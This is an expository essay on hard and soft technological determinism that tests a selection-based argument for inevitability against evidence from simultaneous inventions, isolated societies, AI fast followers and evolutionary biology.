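# Hard and soft determinism in technology, and whether selection makes its future predictable

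## What hard and soft determinism claim about technology

Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops largely by its own logic and largely shapes the society that uses it. Karl Marx wrote the debate's best-known line in 1847, when he tied the hand-mill to the feudal lord and the steam-mill to the industrial capitalist, though scholars still dispute whether he was a determinist. The American economist Thorstein Veblen and his followers developed the idea in the early twentieth century. Most historians of technology now reject determinism. *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), edited by the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, collects thirteen essays on the question. Its publisher says that historians who have closely studied the origins of technologies generally see them as social products, open to democratic control.

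Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human jobs, state a strong form of determinism in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They claim that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilisation. In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people now choose, and bans can delay a technology but not prevent it.

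People who argue about a claim like that often mean different things by "fixed." The usual labels for the positions, hard and soft determinism, add to the confusion because they had meanings in philosophy before anyone applied them to technology.

### Two uses of the same pair of words

The American philosopher William James coined the terms "hard determinism" and "soft determinism" in *The Dilemma of Determinism* (1884), an address on free will to divinity students at Harvard. He defined determinism as the doctrine that the parts of the universe already in place settle what all the other parts will be, so that the present "is compatible with only one totality". Hard determinists accepted that this meant fatality, necessitation and bondage of the will. Soft determinists accepted the same doctrine but called it freedom, because they took being free to mean acting without outside constraint,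 acting rightly, or acquiescing in the law of the whole. James called the soft position "a quagmire of evasion" because it left unanswered the factual question of whether anything else could have happened. Philosophers now call that position compatibilism.

Smith and Leo Marx applied the two terms to technology a century later. According to the course notes *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, their hard determinists attribute the power to change society to technological advance itself, while their soft determinists place technology within a social, economic, political and cultural matrix.

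In James's sense, hard and soft determinists agree completely about what can happen and differ over what to call it, but when the terms are applied to technology, the two sides disagree about what can happen. Hard determinism about technology is the view that the course of technology and its social effects are fixed whatever people choose. Soft determinism is the view that technology and competition narrow the possible outcomes, while choice and circumstance settle which one occurs.

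A person can be a hard determinist about technology but not about human choice, or the reverse. An example from James shows how. He asked his audience to imagine him walking home after the lecture by Divinity Avenue. They were then to imagine that the powers governing the universe wiped out those ten minutes, put him back at the door of the hall, and let him take Oxford Street instead. A determinist has to say that one of the two walks was impossible from eternity, yet nobody who watched both could tell which. James meant this as a defence of chance. But both streets lead to his house, so someone can believe he chose his street freely and still hold that he gets home either way. A believer in free will who is a hard determinist about technology similarly thinks that inventors, ministers and managers choose freely, but that the same machines get invented whatever they choose.

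It is equally consistent to accept universal causation and reject hard determinism about technology. Even if every event, including every human decision, follows by law from earlier events, a different start might have led to different technology. The laws fix the outcome only given everything that came before, which includes many human decisions. A decision that has causes can still cause a treaty, a patent or a factory. Hard determinism about technology adds that the outcome would be the same "whatever people choose", and universal causation does not support that addition. In *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, the philosopher MacIntyre (2015) separated the questions in a similar way. He treated technological determinism as a problem about human agency and set aside the traditional problem of determinism, because he considered questions about agency largely independent of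 questions about causal freedom.

The two debates also differ in whether evidence can help settle them. James thought that no outward evidence could decide his question, because facts about what happened don't show whether something else might have happened instead. Evidence can help with the technological question, because societies, armies and firms have started from many different places, and an observer can check whether they ended up with similar machines and ways of working. Such comparisons are imperfect evidence, since societies copy and conquer each other.

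### A scale of positions, and one strict definition

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, divided technological determinism into the autonomy of technology, meaning the extent to which it develops independently of what people intend, and the extent to which technology shapes society. He arranged theories on a continuum by how much weight they give these two components. Hard determinism is at one end, and at the other is radical social constructivism, which holds that social groups and their interests determine which machines people build and what those machines end up doing.

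Someone can accept one component of determinism without accepting the others. MacIntyre cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that nuclear power systems both require authoritarian structures of power and spread them. This is a strong claim about how technology shapes society, but it leaves open whether anyone had to build a reactor. Conversely, a person could believe that physics leads every advanced society to the reactor sooner or later, but that each society runs its reactors under whatever political arrangements it already has.

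Several writers take positions in the middle of this range. The blog The Frailest Thing describes two of them in its review of *Does Technology Drive History?* The historian Thomas Hughes held that social explanations work best for young technological systems and determinist explanations for mature ones, which have gained what he called momentum. Another historian, Thomas Misa, thought the difference lay in scale. Determinist claims look plausible to someone surveying whole societies over long periods but not to someone studying a single workshop, so he recommended studying institutions larger than the firm and smaller than the market. Dafoe also regards scale as the main factor in which kind of explanation holds. In *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, the communication scholars Paragas and Lin treat technological and social determinism as a continuum rather than a dichotomy.

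The political scientist Bruce Bimber rejected all of this. MacIntyre, drawing on papers from 1990 and 1994, reports that he would call a view technological determinism only if it is both deterministic and about technology. Bimber sorted existing accounts into three groups and tested each against these two requirements.

Normative accounts attribute the power of technology to a culture's devotion to efficiency and mechanical logic. MacIntyre places the French sociologist Jacques Ellul in this group. These accounts fail because the norms are social, so a society could in principle drop them. Unintended-consequences accounts point to unplanned side effects. They fail because unforeseen results show only that people are bad at predicting consequences, which is true of every kind of social action. Only nomological accounts, from the Greek for law, pass both tests. They hold that, given the past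 and present state of technology and the laws of nature, "there is only one possible future course of social change". In Bimber's example, once a society has adopted the railway, the telegraph, large steelworks, a pool of labour, available capital, insurance and banking must all follow in a fixed and predictable order.

Bimber also restricted "technology" to physical artefacts and the material means of producing them, because a definition that includes organisations or know-how already makes social change depend on social factors. He rejected the division of determinism into hard and soft versions, since a doctrine meant to settle how historians explain things needs one firm meaning.

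Very few people fit this definition. The Frailest Thing gives the economist Robert Heilbroner as the representative nomological thinker, but Heilbroner opened *Do Machines Make History?* by saying that machines obviously make history in some sense and just as clearly do not make all of it. After using Karl Marx as a test case, Bimber concluded that a theory of history meeting the standard would be implausible, and he urged scholars to drop the language of determinism. MacIntyre doubts that anyone has ever held the view in its pure form. Barnett and colleagues come about as close as any recent writers, but they still fall short because they qualify their claim with "roughly" and rely on economic incentives, which Bimber would count as a social factor.

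His definition is still useful for marking the end of the scale. But as a test of which views count as determinist, it excludes too much, including any argument from competition, because rivalry between firms or states is a relation between groups of people. Dafoe's approach allows such arguments because it treats views as more or less determinist.

Bimber's strictness does respond to a real worry, though. MacIntyre agrees with him that one common weak version of determinism, which holds only that a set of technologies is "compatible" with a set of social relations, is close to meaningless as an explanation. It offers no way to find out whether a technology and a form of society are compatible, and no reason to care if they are. Soft determinism has the same problem if it amounts to the claim that technology matters along with other things. To be worth testing, it has to specify how far outcomes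 narrow and what narrows them.

### Caused, inevitable and predictable

People often use the word "determined" for three different properties of an outcome. An outcome is caused if earlier events brought it about. It is inevitable if a wide range of starting points and choices would have led to it. It is predictable if an observer can forecast it better than chance. Inevitability and predictability both come in degrees.

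A raindrop that lands on the ridge between two river basins can end up in either of two seas. Wind and slope cause every part of its journey, but a gust that carried it one metre further would have sent it to the other sea. Its destination is therefore caused but not inevitable. By contrast, a drop that falls halfway down the valley side would end up in the same river after almost any gust.

An outcome can be inevitable without being predictable. In 1700, nobody could have given the thousandth decimal of pi except by guessing, with a one in ten chance of being right. Everyone who has since calculated it correctly has found the same digit, whatever their method or reason. Similarly, many routes in technology might lead to one best design for a task, even though nobody can say what that design is until somebody has built it.

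An outcome can also be predictable without having been inevitable. Anyone can forecast with near certainty that drivers in Britain will keep to the left next year, although Britain could have settled on the right, as France did. The forecaster only needs to know which side Britain settled on and how hard it would be to switch.

People who want to deny that something was determined usually call it "contingent", but the word is ambiguous. The philosopher of biology John Beatty distinguished two senses when writing about Stephen Jay Gould's claim that a rerun of the history of life would turn out differently. In the unpredictability sense, an outcome is contingent when what came before does not settle it, so that starting points nobody could tell apart lead to different ends. In the causal-dependence sense, an outcome is contingent upon particular earlier events, and would have been different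 if those events had been different.

James's choice of street, if he was right about it, is contingent in the sense of being unpredictable, while the British rule of the road is contingent in the sense of depending causally on earlier events, and anyone who knows those events can readily predict it. An experimenter can test for unpredictability by repeating the same starting conditions and watching whether the results spread out, and for causal dependence by varying the starting conditions. Only causal dependence is the direct opposite of inevitability, so showing that nobody foresaw an invention does not show that history could have gone without it.

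### What exactly was inevitable?

"Was this technology inevitable?" combines four questions: whether the technology would have appeared at all, when, in what form, and with what social effects. Another of Winner's examples, the mechanical tomato harvester, illustrates the differences. MacIntyre writes that the machines yielded tomatoes that differed from hand-picked ones in taste and plumpness, and that they threatened to put traditional family farms out of business.

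Somebody would probably have built a machine to pick tomatoes eventually, since growers had wages to pay and engineers were already mechanising other crops. It is less clear that the machine had to arrive in the decade it did, and less clear still that it had to take the form it did, since growers could have insisted on a machine gentle enough for the fruit they already grew, or waited for one. The fate of the family farms depended on who could afford the harvester, which in turn depended on credit, farm size and whether neighbours could share one. A person can consistently believe that a tomato harvester was inevitable but that its timing, its form and its effect on family farms were not.

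The answers also depend on how broadly the technology is described. Thousands of possible machines fit the description "some device that harvests fruit", but only one fits "this harvester, with this tomato". A broader description makes it easier to show that many routes lead to the technology, but showing this is less informative. Barnett and colleagues take a position on whether technologies will appear, in what order and in roughly what form. They concede much about timing, since they allow that bans cause delay. A forty-year delay might look trivial on the scale of civilisations, but it would last the whole working life of the people concerned.

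### The selection argument

Determinists need a mechanism, and competition is the obvious candidate. MacIntyre complains that Bimber gives no mechanism for his inevitable sequence, and proposes an evolutionary process. Dafoe proposes a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism, which says that competition in war and trade pushes societies towards the technologies and institutions that give an advantage.

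The argument is about organisational structures, which are repeatable ways of arranging people, machines and rules, such as a factory, a conscript army or a firm run by AI agents. Selection is change in a population of these structures that happens because some variants survive, grow or attract imitators more than others. The argument has six premises.

1. Technical facts limit which structures can work.
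2. People keep trying variants.
3. Competition removes or converts the users of less effective structures, and nobody can suspend it.
4. What wins is copied faithfully.
5. The same few structures win from almost any start.
6. An observer can tell in advance which structures these are.

In a simplified cloth trade, some people weave at home, some in small workshops and some in factories. A steam engine drives looms through shafts and belts, which work only over short distances, so the looms have to stand close together (premise 1). Owners try different building sizes, shift lengths and ways of dividing tasks (premise 2). Factory cloth sells for less, and no guild or government can hold the price up, so home weavers go out of business or take factory jobs (premise 3). New owners copy the successful layout and rules closely enough to get the same savings (premise 4).

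These four premises imply that technological change has a direction. Factories spread through the trade even if no one intended a society of factories. MacIntyre concludes no more than this. He deliberately calls technological change "inexorable" rather than "inevitable", meaning that it proceeds by selection, beyond the control of the people who carry it out, but may still take different courses in different societies. He compares it to a footpath that walkers keep open by using it, though none of them intends to maintain it and it might originally have run somewhere else.

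The argument needs premise 5 to conclude that an outcome is inevitable, and not just that change has a direction. In the cloth trade, the premise implies that factories would have won even if events had happened in a different order, for instance if cheap electric motors, which can drive a single loom in a cottage, had come before steam. Factories might still have won because of easier supervision or the cost of moving yarn, but the first four premises don't establish this. Competition selects only among the variants people have tried, and a structure with an early lead may change the conditions under which its rivals compete.

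Premise 6 adds predictability, which depends on what an observer can know as well as on the trade itself. Before any steam-powered mill existed, someone in 1700 would have had to know that the factory was going to win. The argument can hold through premise 5 and fail at premise 6, as with the decimal of pi. A weaker kind of foresight does not need premise 5. An observer who arrives when factories already make most of the cloth and still undersell everyone else can forecast their further spread without taking a view on whether they would have won from another start. So evidence that history was contingent, in the sense of causal dependence, counts against inevitability but still allows a good deal of short-range forecasting.

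Hard determinism requires all of premise 3, including the clause that nobody can suspend competition. If a treaty, monopoly or law can protect a less effective structure for as long as people wish, the outcome depends on their choices, and the position becomes soft determinism. A soft determinist can accept that competition sometimes weakens and that copying is sometimes poor, and will then expect survival to depend less closely on effectiveness.

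A chain of six premises is also easy to overrate. If each premise has a 90 per cent probability, assuming the ones before it hold, the probability that all six hold is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. Premises 1 and 2 probably deserve more than 90 per cent, but the claims "nobody can suspend it" and "from almost any start" are so sweeping that they should start much lower.

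## How prerequisites order inventions, and what simultaneous discovery shows

Some inventions cannot come before others. Nobody could build a telescope until somebody had learned to grind lenses, or make electric lighting until somebody had found a way to generate electricity. This part of the selection argument's first premise, that technical facts limit which structures can work, is beyond serious dispute. Determinists usually draw a stronger conclusion from it. Barnett and colleagues, who use both examples, describe technology as a tree that people discover rather than forge, and infer that separate societies will follow much the same route through it.

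The image comes from games. In *Civilization*, a board game from 1980, and in Sid Meier's better-known video game of 1991, players must acquire basic technologies before advanced ones. In the magazine Asterisk, the builder of a historical version explains that the structure is, strictly speaking, a directed acyclic graph. Each technology is a point, and an arrow runs from each prerequisite to whatever depends on it. The graph is "directed" because the arrows run one way, and "acyclic" because they never lead back to where they started, since no technology can depend on itself, even indirectly. The historical graph has more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 links.

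### An order is not a route

A graph of this kind rules out many possible histories but leaves many others open, because it fixes the order of only some pairs of inventions. The telescope and the microscope both need lenses, but neither needs the other, so a society that grinds lenses can build both in either order, only one, or neither. If ten devices each need lenses and nothing else, people can invent them in more than 3.6 million orders, and a society that grinds lenses could have any of 1,024 sets of them.

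The arrows in a historical graph also make the order look stricter than it was, because they record what influenced an invention, which may not be what it needed. *Asterisk* traces the film camera back to Samuel Colt's revolver, which gave the astronomer Pierre Janssen the idea for a rotating camera that he used to photograph the transit of Venus in 1874. His camera inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired the camera that Thomas Edison's laboratory produced in 1891. Cinema needed some way of taking pictures in quick succession, but few people would say it needed the revolver.

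Inventions can also appear long after they become possible. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, and the Egyptians had water clocks, which work on a similar principle, at least 3,500 years ago. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first fully mechanical clocks in Europe. A determinist could answer, perhaps rightly, that some other prerequisite was missing, such as suitable sand or a demand for portable timekeeping. But if determinists add a prerequisite whenever an invention is late, their claim that inventions appear soon after they become possible is true by definition.

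Heilbroner made the classic case for a fixed sequence in 1967. He believed that the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so a society must go through the age of the hand-mill before the steam-mill, steam before hydroelectric power, and electricity before nuclear power. His first piece of evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. His second was that technology makes no sudden leaps; nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. His third was that many scientists, he thought, would be willing to predict the world's general technical capabilities twenty-five or fifty years ahead. The third is weak because willingness to predict is not evidence of accuracy, and Heilbroner himself cited a catalogue of failed forecasts.

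He claimed only that this evidence made the idea plausible, and gave two reasons why a sequence should exist. These are the stock of knowledge and material competence, meaning what an age can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Many other industries also have to change their products to suit a new machine, which takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital.

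Both reasons are good, but they support a limit on how early an invention can appear better than they support a single avenue of development. A hydroelectric plant has no steam engine, though building it takes metalworking that came from the age of steam. To establish a fixed sequence, Heilbroner would have to show that no society could have learned to work metal that well without steam, for instance by using water power, and he does not try to.

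He also limited the claim to societies that want to develop a technology of production, and accepted that rewards and policy influence where those societies apply it. His example is the system of interchangeable parts, for which France, England and the United States all had the technical prerequisites. The French introduced it first and the English later did so independently, but it failed to take root in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

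### Lists of simultaneous discoveries

Determinists rely most heavily on simultaneous discovery, the first of Heilbroner's pieces of evidence. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, do not depend on any single inventor, and are unknowable in advance. They therefore accepted something like inevitability but rejected the predictability that Heilbroner later claimed.

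The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples", and discoveries that only one person makes "singletons". Barnett and colleagues quote him as saying that multiples are in principle the dominant pattern in science, and that singletons need a special explanation. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) held that a discovery becomes inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The second condition leaves room for choice, because governments, firms and universities influence what investigators work on. Kelly (2010) went further and took simultaneous invention as a sign that a rerun of history would produce the same inventions in a very similar sequence.

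Barnett and colleagues give three cases of simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876 the lawyers of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the US patent office for nearly identical telephones, Bell's as the fifth filing that day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011), a law professor at Stanford, adds that Bell had not yet got his telephone to work. He also claims that almost all of the hundreds of significant technologies that researchers have surveyed were developed by two or more independent teams.

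A list of simultaneous discoveries cannot show how common they are, however long it is, because the people who compile such lists don't count the discoveries made only once. The economist Matt Clancy makes this objection in *How common is independent discovery?* and looks for studies that began with a whole population of ideas. In structural biology, where scientists deposit almost every protein model in a shared database before publication, Hill and Stein found that separate teams had been working on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9 per cent of cases. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies a similar figure, about 2.5 per cent per project. For patents the rate looks far lower. The US patent office used to hold a proceeding to decide who had been first when two groups applied to patent substantially the same invention. It decided only 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014, or about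 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, searched the histories of about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 for rival efforts. He found some kind of independent parallel effort for 105 of them, counting failed attempts and workable descriptions on paper. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. That is much higher than Clancy's 2 or 3 per cent, probably because important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein's data fit this explanation, since proteins that several teams solved earned 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. Potter's figure is still well below Lemley's "almost all".

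Potter had to decide in each case whether the second inventor had worked independently or copied the first. Thomas Hancock patented a way of vulcanising rubber in England, but he seems to have started work only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber and working out how Goodyear had made it. Hancock might not have succeeded without Goodyear's example, so Potter tried to leave such cases out. He could be surer about the transistor, because Bell Labs discovered only when it came to patent the device in 1948 that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in 1926. Lilienfeld probably never built one.

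### The ideas that nobody had

Even a high rate of multiples does not mean that somebody will find every idea. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed why by treating discovery as a matter of chance. Suppose that many people are at work, that each has a small probability of hitting on a particular idea, and that none of them affects the others. The number who find it then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare and independent events. If an idea has m discoverers on average, the probability that exactly k people find it is

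P(k) = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!

where e is about 2.718. The probability that nobody finds it is e⁻ᵐ.

| Average number of discoverers (m) | Nobody finds it | One person finds it | Several people find it | Multiples as a share of ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 95% |

Historians can see only the ideas that somebody found. At m = 1, 42 per cent of those are multiples, enough to fill a long list, even though people have missed more than a third of the ideas they could have found. For 99 per cent of ideas to have at least one discoverer, m has to be about 4.6, and about 95 per cent of known inventions should then be multiples.

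Potter's figures fall well short of that. If 38 per cent of the inventions that people made were multiples, the formula gives an m of about 0.9, with 41 per cent of comparable ideas missed. His broader count, which includes failures and paper descriptions, gives an m of about 1.4, with 24 per cent missed.

These percentages are only rough estimates. Some ideas attract far more searchers than others, and neglected ideas mostly drop out of the record, so the formula understates the share of ideas missed. Publicity has the opposite effect. Once Bell's telephone was public knowledge, nobody had a reason to invent it again, so people who would eventually have done so were never counted.

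An idea counted as missed has only been missed so far. If people keep searching at the same rate, m grows in proportion to time, so an idea that averages one discoverer every 25 years will average 4.6 after 115 years. Clancy makes a similar calculation from the rates for scientific papers. If someone drops a project and the chance that anyone else completes it is 2 or 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that it is still undone after twenty years. For an important idea with a 10 per cent annual chance, the figure is 12 per cent. He warns that the annual chance may change, because neighbouring discoveries could make an idea easier to find or the field could move on.

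Clancy concludes that the main ideas in science and technology have many potential discoverers, while the details have few. He thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried, because his list includes some inventions of that kind, such as electrical induction, and its overall rate of simultaneous discovery is still high. He accepts that this is weak evidence, because he did not calculate the rate for those inventions separately.

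### Shared knowledge

Historians call two inventors independent when neither copied the other, but the two may still have started from the same conditions. Hall and Héroult could both read the chemistry of the 1880s, and both lived in industrial economies where cheap aluminium would sell. Their simultaneous discovery suggests that finding the process did not depend on luck in one laboratory. But because their starting points were so similar, it does not show whether a world with a different history of chemistry would have arrived at the same process.

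Lemley explains simultaneous invention mostly by what inventors have in common. They respond to the same new demand or the same fall in the price of a component, such as a battery, and they work within the same physics and share the same knowledge of it. He cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argued that simultaneous invention becomes more common as more people gain access to a shared base of knowledge. Yet Mokyr (2001) argued in a draft chapter that the history of technology was much more contingent than people normally suppose.

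War provides a rough test because it cuts off the sharing. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of science during the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and citations to the other side's work fell by 85 per cent. The researchers compared paper titles and found that, before 1914, American titles resembled those from Germany and its allies about as much as they resembled one another. During the war, the two groups grew less alike every year. They stopped diverging when the journals began to circulate again, but did not fully converge.

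The Cold War separated scientists for longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, then found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy is cautious about how much to read into this. When the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematics became available, the number of American papers and the citations to them changed little. The most important results may have crossed the border earlier, or both sides may have found them.

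### Societies that developed apart

Societies that developed on different continents for thousands of years are a much better test of inevitability than the wartime scientists, who had a common education and were apart for a few years or decades. Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spanish who arrived in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Both peoples had irrigated and terraced farmland, cities on rectangular grids around public squares, dyed cotton clothing, currency, the concept of zero and monumental stone buildings. Both had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, officials who collected taxes and, according to Barnett and colleagues, standing professional armies.

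Intensive farming and tax-collecting states arose separately in the Old World and the New, which is hard to explain without some strong common pressure. But these parallels are less independent than they look. Spain got zero from India through Arabic mathematics, and the Aztecs inherited much from earlier Mesoamerican peoples. The comparison is therefore between two hemispheres, and it provides only one pair of cases, however many parallels are listed.

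Barnett and colleagues also left out the differences. Unlike the Aztecs, the Spanish could send an army across an ocean and had steel weapons and guns. Mesoamerican potters put wheels on small clay figures, but archaeologists have found no Mesoamerican carts. These differences matter more to the selection argument than parallels such as both sides having armies, because competition acts mostly on differences, and these directly affect who wins a war.

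In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas describes societies that did without technologies others treated as basic, or that solved common problems in unusual ways. Cahokia, a city near modern St Louis, had a complex hierarchy and dominated its region without a writing system. Pacific navigators recorded what they knew of the sea in charts made of sticks. The Khitan, who ruled part of northern China from the tenth century, had one administration for nomads and another for farmers.

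A determinist may reply that these were not fully technological civilisations, but Maas objects that this makes the argument circular. If we define a civilisation as a society with writing, cities and monuments, then all civilisations will have converged on them. The surviving evidence has a similar bias. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers at Peshawar that were at least 400 feet high, but lightning burned them down. Because stone lasts longer than wood, great societies will appear to have built in stone whether or not most of them did.

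Heilbroner later gave determinists a more principled reason to set such cases aside. As Maas quotes him, technical change before capitalism looks more contingent because no "economic force field" yet guided it. Maas replies that scholars disagree about what made the industrial revolution possible, so they cannot say which earlier branches led towards it. Heilbroner's argument also weakens any case for determinism that relies on the Aztecs, because if societies without capitalist markets are poor evidence about technology, the parallels between the Aztecs and the Spanish count for as little as the differences.

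As with the tomato harvester, the answer depends on how broadly the observer describes the technology. "A way of storing information outside human memory" covers Spanish books, Aztec painted manuscripts and stick charts. "Writing" still covers the first two but excludes Cahokia, and "an alphabet" covers only the Spanish books. Lists of simultaneous inventions raise the same problem. Potter counts the steam turbine as a simultaneous invention, although Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons built different types, and INSEAD Knowledge reports that social scientists have argued for decades over what counts as the same idea. Heilbroner quoted a count of 21 different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways of controlling birth as a sign that invention follows a determinate course. Such clusters suggest that people everywhere work on similar problems, but also that most problems have many solutions,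 which weighs against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that there is often only one efficient method.

A claim of convergence is therefore informative only if a society could have fed and governed itself without fitting the description. Writing passes this test, because Cahokia was a large hierarchical society without it. The separate invention of writing in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica is so evidence of a strong tendency, though Cahokia shows that the tendency has exceptions. In a later essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a similar view of technology in general. He suspects that the major paradigms tend to appear eventually, but that policy and accident can have a large effect on their timing, sequence and details. This is a form of soft determinism, and it fits the evidence from multiples and isolated societies better than a fixed route does.

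### Fast followers in AI

Barnett and colleagues extend their argument to AI. They infer from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train a language model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, a short delay compared with the hourglass's. But GPT-4 also needed a suitable design, an enormous quantity of text and a company willing to pay for the attempt, and Barnett and colleagues already knew the outcome when they chose which prerequisite to measure the delay from.

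When rival companies match a leading AI model within months, the short lag mainly measures how fast an advantage spreads, so it doesn't show that no single firm was necessary. The distinction between Hancock and Lilienfeld matters here because rivals can copy the leader. AI researchers change employers and read each other's papers, and a firm can study a competitor's released model or train its own model on the outputs. Even if the competitor keeps its methods secret, others learn from its success that the ability is achievable and worth spending money on. The speed of copying matters a great deal to any company or government hoping to keep a lead, or to hold a technology back by acting alone.

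A rival's result counts as independent only if the rival was well on the way to it before the leader's became public. Some AI firms probably meet that condition for some advances. But nearly all of them build on the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, and train on much the same public text. Their similar results are far more like those of Hall and Héroult, two chemists who had the same books, than like inventions made on two continents that had been out of contact for 10,000 years.

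## What natural selection needs, and how repeatable its results are

The selection argument takes its mechanism from biology. Biologists can test it more easily than historians can, because they can run the same stretch of history more than once. Since 1989 they have also debated a claim very close to the argument's fifth premise, which is that the same few structures win from almost any starting point.

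### Three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in success). Parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same (inheritance). While all three hold, the population's make-up will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, although he offers two new versions.

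Lewontin's conditions correspond to premises 2, 3 and 4 of the selection argument: people try variants, competition sorts them, and newcomers copy the winners. Lewontin, a geneticist, allowed for cultural inheritance as well as genetic. Firms could therefore in principle evolve this way if their methods pass to later firms reliably enough, and so could AI systems.

Lewontin did not think selection requires scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. He describes experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues copied RNA molecules in a test tube. When they added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, starting from equal numbers, the mutants would outnumber the originals by about 42,000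 to 1 within an hour, even if no original molecule disappeared. Premise 3, that competition removes or converts the users of worse structures, is therefore stronger than selection requires.

Selection can also act on several levels at once, and the levels can conflict. In the fungus *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle spreads inside cells by suppressing the normal kind, but a fungus that contains only the mutant dies. Lewontin saw no logical obstacle to selection among whole populations or species, but he warned that biologists had widely accepted the idea with almost no direct evidence. Firms and states are groups too, so an argument about them needs evidence that selection acts on the groups and not only on the people in them.

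### Landscapes with one peak and with several

The three conditions guarantee change but not a particular outcome. Biologists often picture the possible outcomes as a landscape. Each point is a genotype, meaning a full set of genes, and neighbouring points differ by one mutation. Height represents fitness, or reproductive success, in a given environment. Selection tends to push a population uphill.

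A landscape with only two possible mutations is enough to show why its shape matters. The fitness values here are invented.

| Genotype | Fitness with one peak | Fitness with two peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mutation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First mutation only | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Second mutation only | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Both mutations | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With one peak, every step towards having both mutations is an improvement, so populations get there in either order. With two peaks, a population that starts with neither mutation stays where it is, because each mutation is harmful alone. A population that already has the first mutation can climb to a fitness of 1.10 by gaining the second, or climb to 1.00 and stop there by losing the first. Selection favours both changes, and chance determines which occurs first.

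Geneticists call this kind of interaction epistasis, meaning that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Epistasis gives history a lasting influence. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if every mutation had the same effect regardless of the others, later changes would not depend on earlier ones and there would be no meaningful contingency.

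Real landscapes have too many dimensions to draw, and they change shape when the environment does. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018), a review of the evidence on repeatability, also points out a risk of circular reasoning. Biologists mostly infer a landscape's shape from how populations evolved on it, so they cannot then use that shape to explain why the populations diverged.

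### Better variants that die out

Even on a fitness landscape with one peak, a beneficial mutation can be lost. It begins in a single individual, which may die for unrelated reasons before it reproduces.

Suppose that the carriers of a mutation leave 1 + s offspring on average, while everyone else leaves one, and that the actual number varies according to the Poisson distribution, the formula that Simonton applied to discoverers. Let p be the probability that the mutation's line of descent survives. The line dies out only if the lines of all the offspring die out, which gives

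1 − p = e⁻⁽¹⁺ˢ⁾ᵖ

When s is small, the solution is close to p = 2s, a result that the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage (s = 0.01) therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming established. Even a mutation with a 10 per cent advantage is lost more than 80 per cent of the time.

The improvement is more likely to survive if the same mutation arises repeatedly. If it arises independently 35 times, the chance that at least one line survives is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51 per cent. With 228 origins, the chance is about 99 per cent.

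If the mutation arises 35 times on each of two identical islands, there is a 50 per cent chance that one island ends up with it and the other does not, even though it is beneficial on both. With 228 origins on each island, the two would almost always match. The repeatability of selection therefore depends on how many times a mutation arises as well as on which variant is best.

Premise 2 of the selection argument therefore has to be that people keep trying the better structure after it fails for unrelated reasons, not just that somebody tries it once. The percentages don't carry over directly to technology, because people can recognise a promising variant and protect it while it is rare.

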